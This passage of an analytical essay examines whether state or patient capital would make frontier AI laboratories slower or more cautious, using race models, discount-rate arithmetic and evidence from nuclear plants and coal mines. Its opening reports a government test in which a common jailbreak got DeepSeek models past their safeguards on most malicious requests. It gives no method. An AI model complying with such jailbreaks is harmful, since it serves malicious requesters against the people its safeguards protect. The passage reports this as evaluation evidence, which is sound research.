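DeepSeek's weak safety record also predates its outside investors. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The most secure of them complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The department also promotes American AI, and anyone can download and modify the DeepSeek model, but the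 gap is too large for the department's interest alone to explain, and it arose at a company that a private hedge fund had financed.

Some of the more detailed safety work outside the United States has come from organisations closer to the state than DeepSeek was. In July 2025, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI, and tested a range of models against it. G42, in Abu Dhabi, had published its own framework that February. Neither the laboratory nor G42 was developing the world's most capable models, so publishing limits put them at less of a disadvantage than it would put a company in a close race.

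Regulation also affects the comparison. Since January 2026 a California law has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, so some of what American companies publish now reflects the law rather than their own or their shareholders' choices. China requires providers to assess generative AI services and register them before offering them to the public, but does not publish the assessment results. A Chinese laboratory may therefore undergo more official testing than its publications suggest, although the tests mostly cover political and other banned content.

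Companies also differ in their resources. Evaluating a model for dangerous abilities takes staff and computing power, and Chinese developers have much less computing power. A company that publishes its model weights has fewer safeguards to document, because users can remove many of them. Such a company will score lower on an index that rewards published policies, regardless of who owns it.

A fair test would need laboratories in the same country, under the same rules and with similar resources, that differ only in their investors. Zhipu and Moonshot come closest, but the index did not cover Moonshot, and two companies would prove little. DeepSeek could offer a comparison over time, since its December 2025 grade came before its first outside funding round, but its new computing power, growing staff and preparations for a stock market listing will also affect its later grades.

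## Whether patient capital would make frontier AI slower or more cautious

Investors can change how a laboratory behaves without setting contract conditions, because the return they expect affects how long the laboratory can wait. Pace, or how quickly a laboratory develops more capable models, is separate from caution, or how much it does to prevent accidents at each stage. A laboratory that cannot buy enough chips may be slow but careless, while a rich one can hire more safety staff and still release a new model every few months. Policy can also address one without the other. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, as Gan notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

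### What a year's delay costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory has a finished model worth 100 to its owners if they release it now. The chance of a major accident is 3 percent, and another year of testing would cut it to 1 percent. An accident would cost the owners 500, so waiting would save them 2 percent of 500, or 10, on average.

Waiting also means they receive the 100 a year later. If investors demand a yearly return of r, 100 received next year is worth 100/(1 + r) today, so the delay costs them (r/(1 + r)) × 100, plus anything the laboratory loses to rivals in the meantime.

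| Return investors demand | Owners' loss in an accident | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Decision if there are no rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 500 | 10 | 20 | Release |
| 15% | 500 | 10 | 13 | Release |
| 5% | 500 | 10 | 4.8 | Wait |
| 5% | 200 | 4 | 4.8 | Release |

The owners break even on waiting at a required return of about 11 percent. At 5 percent they wait, unless the delay would also make them lose more than 5.2 to rivals. Discounting the cost of the accident as well would change these figures slightly but would not change any of the decisions.

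An investor that requires a 15 percent annual return will still prefer that a laboratory release a model without delay, even if the investor is willing to hold its shares for twenty years. Delay costs investors little only when their required return is low, as with concessionary capital. The long horizons of sovereign funds that pay market prices should therefore not by themselves lead American laboratories to delay releases.

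Chinese funds often insist on redemption clauses. A long horizon does help when such a clause would otherwise fall due during the delay, because the founder could lose far more than a year's return. DeepSeek's first outside investors mostly accepted a five-year lock-up instead.

If the state absorbs part of the losses, so that an accident costs the owners only 200, they release even at 5 percent. A government that offers both cheap money and protection from losses therefore gives the laboratory one reason to wait and another to release.

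The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the company. If an accident cost the public another 2,000, the year of testing would be worth 50 in total, more than enough to justify waiting even at 25 percent. A state that counted this harm as its own would wait when private owners would not. A fund manager judged only on returns would have no more reason to count it than a private investor.

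Delay might also reduce risk less than the example assumes. Nuclear licensing provides one of the few measurements. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that when regulators spent 1 percent longer reviewing an American reactor's operating licence, the reactor later had about 0.4 percent fewer reportable safety events. At that rate, doubling the review time would cut events by about a quarter. A similar cut in the example would lower the chance of an accident from 3 to about 2.3 percent and save the owners 3.6. That is less than the delay costs them at a required return of 5 percent. The reactors with long reviews may have differed from the others in ways the study could not control for, and a month of testing an AI model may reveal more than a month of licence review. Still, the case for waiting depends as much on what the laboratory learns during the year as on who owns it.

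### A race between laboratories

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals affect a laboratory's choice of precautions. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

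The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

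Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, because s is the chance that the winner's AI works. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and at that level no team wants to change its choice. If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The table shows the result when μ is 1.

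| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

The model assumes that the race has one winner, each team decides only once, and precautions slow a team down but cost no money. Its probabilities are not forecasts, but it is useful for showing the direction in which each term moves the result.

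### Which terms state money could change

A government that finances a laboratory which would otherwise have dropped out adds a team to the race, which raises the risk. This applies only to serious contenders, and most of the developers who rushed out Chinese language models in 2023 were not.

State money can also narrow the gap between the leader and the next team. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, the highest level at which the second team still gives up. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader sets its safety at 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If a government helps the second team close the gap to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80 percent. The same money would have made the race safer if it had gone to the leader.

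Shared ownership could reduce enmity between laboratories. An investor with equal shares in two laboratories has no financial reason to care which of them wins, and if such investors controlled both, the laboratories would have less reason to hurry. Abu Dhabi's MGX owns shares in three rival laboratories, but as a minority shareholder it cannot make their managers indifferent to which one wins. A government that regards a foreign laboratory's success as a national defeat increases enmity.

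Guarantees would raise a team's payoff after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects every firm equally, with a payoff of 0. If state protection left each team with a payoff of d instead, the same calculation would give s = μ(1 − d)/(en). For five teams with enmity of 0.5, a guarantee that preserved a fifth of the value of success would lower safety from 0.4 to 0.32 and raise the risk of disaster from 60 to 68 percent. This applies only to accidents that leave a government able to pay, which excludes a catastrophe that ruins everyone.

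Finally, a government could set the safety level directly by making its funding conditional on precautions. No publicly known investment in a frontier laboratory has such a condition.

### Patience in a race that takes time

The model by Armstrong and colleagues does not include time and therefore has no interest rate, so investors' patience cannot affect its results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can slow to the speed of safety research, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium because one firm would do better by slowing down. At intermediate levels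 of danger, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Patience makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that values distant profits gives more weight to the dangers that grow over a long race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the overall measure of danger is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both restraint and permanent racing are possible. Halving the discount rate alone raises the measure to about 1.26, which rules out permanent racing. The effect disappears if the danger stays constant however far the technology gets ahead of safety. A patient firm that expects little harm to itself may still race.

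A shared investor might also help by having inside information about both companies. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually increases the danger. For example, with two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when nobody knows any team's capability and 67 percent when everyone knows all of them. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot react to a rival that breaks an agreement. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that rivals may compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners if they discover they are close.

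Gan estimates how much patience matters compared with the other reasons to race. In his model, three laboratories go through a dangerous period that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls the hurdle. He measures the hurdle as cumulative hazard, which is nearly the same as probability when risks are small.

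A racing laboratory would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the danger by at least 8.3 percent. Investors' preference for earlier profits accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this threshold. Another 0.5 points arise because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the hope of winning the market. If all three acted as one, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

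Patient money hardly matters on these figures, where even investors who demanded no return would lower the hurdle only to 7.5, but this result depends on how Gan treats discounting. Gan assumes that laboratories discount the future at 3 percent a year, far below what venture investors usually want, and attributes whatever this leaves unexplained to competition for the market. If the laboratories' investors demanded a 25 percent return, time and the uncounted danger together would explain about 6.3 of the 8.3 points, leaving 2 for competition. Moving all three laboratories to money that costs 5 percent would then lower the hurdle to about 3.3.

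In Gan's calibration, laboratories facing a hurdle of 3.3 would spend between 3 and 11 percent of their computing power on making models more capable, instead of 50 percent. The dangerous period would last more than 27 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to between 33 and 53 percent. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with a very high starting risk, not from measurements of any laboratory. The calculation shows that the value of patient capital depends on how impatient the laboratories are now. Founders who control the votes, as Liang Wenfeng does at DeepSeek, may also ignore the return their investors want.

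A single patient laboratory reduces the risk much less. Gan calculates that if one of the three slows almost to a halt, the others reduce their research share from 50 to only 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. A rule that held all three to the same slow pace would cut that chance to 6 percent. If a government instead paid for a fourth laboratory, the hurdle would rise to 10.6 percent and all four would move to the maximum research share. That share might rise less if each new laboratory brought its own danger, but the total risk would still increase.

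Money for safety can also speed up development. When every laboratory in the model raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 54 percent. It would fall further if the laboratories did not respond to the lower danger by raising their research share to 75 percent. A state investor who paid only for more testing might therefore make laboratories more cautious but also speed up development.

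### Why a central funder struggles to stop

A laboratory may take fewer precautions if it has a soft budget constraint. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* that such constraints, usually attributed to politics, can arise even when the funder cares only about profit.

Suppose a good project costs one unit of money and finishes in a year, while a poor one needs a second year and a second unit. The bank cannot tell them apart at the start. After a year it discovers that a project is poor, but spending the second unit would finish it and return 1.3. The bank pays, because it then loses 0.7 in total instead of 1. People with poor projects expect this and apply for money, because they gain personally from a finished project.

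Now suppose the bank has only 1 to lend and must persuade a second bank to supply the rest. The first bank has to share the return, so it puts less effort into supervising the project. The second bank cannot see that effort and expects it to be low. If the expected return falls to 0.9, nobody pays to finish the project. People with poor projects then stop applying, since a half-finished project does them no good.

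The problem gets worse if the central funder is public-spirited. Suppose finishing a project costs 1, returns only 0.8 to the funder, and gives the project's managers personal benefits worth 0.4. A profit-seeking funder would stop the project, but one that counted everyone's benefits would pay to finish it, because they total 1.2.

The same discipline discourages good projects that take a long time. Suppose capable people can choose between a quick project that turns 1 into 1.2 and a long one that turns 2 into 3. If funders are small and refuse to refinance anything unfinished, they all choose the quick project. With ten applicants, eight of them capable, the small funders' projects gain 1.6. A large funder that always refinanced would gain 1 on each of the eight long projects and lose 0.7 on each of the two poor ones, for a total gain of 6.6. But if only three of the ten were capable, the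 large funder would lose 1.9, while the small funders' projects would still gain 0.6.

Safety research that takes several years to show results resembles the long project, so a large, patient funder should be better at supporting it. But the same funder would find it hard to make a credible threat to close a laboratory. If tests find a serious flaw after a laboratory has spent nine-tenths of its budget, finishing the model costs little compared with its value, and the managers know that the state will judge it worth finishing.

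The analogy is weaker where an AI model is both dangerous and profitable. In Dewatripont and Maskin's analysis, a second bank refuses to refinance poor projects because they lose money. Private investors would refinance a laboratory whose risky model was about to become very profitable, so dividing the capital among many funders would not stop the laboratory. The Chinese state is also not a single funder, since its cities, ministries and banks have separate budgets.

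### Ownership and safety at reactors and mines

Nuclear power, another hazardous industry, provides evidence on how changes in ownership affect safety. Around 2000, price-regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not and found that safety improved at the sold reactors, even as they generated more electricity. Critics had feared that the new owners would cut corners.

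In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) suggests that merchant owners took better care of their plants because an unsafe event could force a long shutdown and cost them a lot of profit, while regulated utilities could pass on their costs and had less to lose. The improvement itself is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and it was not statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Still, the evidence gives little support to the fear that profit-seeking owners would make the plants less safe.

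Hausman's result is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always reduces caution, but it applies to AI only if an accident would be as costly to a laboratory as a shutdown is to a reactor's owner. Hausman stresses that the result depends on a strong regulator able to close unsafe plants. She also notes that the data cover minor events rather than catastrophes, and that limited liability means owners do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe. An owner about to close a plant might skip repairs because it has little future profit to protect. A laboratory running out of money is in a similar position, and patient capital could give it more future profit to protect.

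Evidence from Chinese companies suggests that government ties can make workplaces more dangerous. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied listed firms between 2008 and 2013 and called a firm connected if one of its top executives had held a high government post. Connected firms had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other firms, according to NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*. In Fisman and Wang's preferred estimates, which adjust for other differences, the death rate was two to three times as high at connected firms.

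The pattern also appeared within the same firm as connected executives came and went, which makes it less likely that connected firms were simply in more dangerous businesses. Regulators seem to have scrutinized connected firms less. No major safety audit was publicly reported at any connected firm, while the rate at comparable unconnected firms was just under 5 percent. The gap in deaths narrowed in provinces that made officials' promotion depend on meeting safety targets.

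Fisman and Wang's results did not change when they accounted for state ownership, so the danger came from connections rather than ownership. A passive state shareholder might therefore do no harm. But a city that both owns part of an AI laboratory and supervises it could protect it in the same way, particularly if officials' careers depend on the laboratory's growth. Comparisons of ownership alone are hard to interpret. In the 2000s, China's large state-owned coal mines had better safety records than its small township mines, which were mostly collective or private. But the small mines were also the least regulated, and large mines have concealed accidents too.

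American coal mines give more support to the case for patient owners. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed mines that moved between private and publicly listed owners. Under listed owners, violations of the kind that seldom lead to an accident rose by nearly 57 percent, and deaths rose about fourfold relative to the sample average. Output per hour worked rose by 13 percent. The whole effect occurred in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders could not tell bad luck from bad management, so managers tried to look productive by taking risks that would probably go unnoticed.

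An AI laboratory's managers face a similar temptation, because skipping a safety test will usually have no visible consequence. The main difficulty is that private owners are not necessarily patient. Gilje and Wittry cite research by Cohn and colleagues, who found that workplace safety improved after private equity firms bought listed companies, although such firms expect high returns and usually sell within several years. The benefit may come from owners who know the business well enough to recognise bad luck. DeepSeek told small state investors little about its business, so they are in no position to do that.

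### How state money could slow development

The best argument that state money would slow frontier AI combines several of these effects. An owner that accepts a 5 percent return can allow a year of testing that an owner demanding 25 percent would skip. A laboratory with secure funding can support slow safety research and doesn't have to impress investors before every funding round. Patient owners give more weight to the dangers at the end of a race, which makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. A state also bears harm that private shareholders can ignore, such as damage to critical infrastructure and the cost of caring for victims.

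But money on easy terms leaves the decision to the laboratory. In the example of the year's delay, a laboratory whose investors demand 25 percent would lose 20 by waiting and gain 10. A government could change the laboratory's decision by replacing all its capital with money that costs 5 percent, which would be worth about 15 to the laboratory in that year whether or not it waited. The government could instead offer slightly more than 10, paid only if the laboratory completed the tests, which would cost less. A regulator could also require the tests without paying anything.

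The argument that patient capital would make frontier AI slower or more cautious is strongest when a state accepts lower returns, lets the laboratory bear its own losses and attaches conditions to the money. It is weak for sovereign funds that buy shares at market prices. Even if a government met all three conditions at one laboratory, the others may keep racing.

### How state money could speed a race

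The opposing argument is that patient capital would speed up frontier AI, because laboratories would mostly spend it on computing power, as DeepSeek wanted to do when it turned to outside investors. Cheaper capital would therefore let laboratories build models sooner, however long they then spent testing them. If the money went to laboratories that are behind, it would also shorten the leaders' lead and reduce the time they feel able to spend on precautions.

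Governments usually invest in frontier AI partly so that their own country will lead, or at least not depend on others. This motive raises the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), which models a race between two states, treats enmity as one of the main influences on how much risk each will take, along with their relative knowledge and the performance they give up for safety. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players who find coming second intolerable will race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. A year's delay costs little at a required return of 5 percent, but a minister who believes that the other side will use the year to win would still see it as a large loss.

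*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. Even if officials intend a fund as insurance against dependence, rival governments may see it as an attempt to win and put more money into their own laboratories. The state's stake in a laboratory may also make local regulators more lenient and the laboratory's managers more confident of a rescue.

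How much of this happens depends on how much the state's money adds to what a laboratory could do without it. DeepSeek, which turned investors away in both of its 2026 funding rounds, could probably have bought about as much computing power without the state's share. Export controls may also stop a Chinese laboratory from buying the chips it wants with the extra money. Public money is likely to speed up development most at laboratories that private investors hesitate to fund, such as Zhipu when several cities invested in it in 2025. These laboratories have fewer alternatives, so a government also has the most bargaining power to ask them for precautions.
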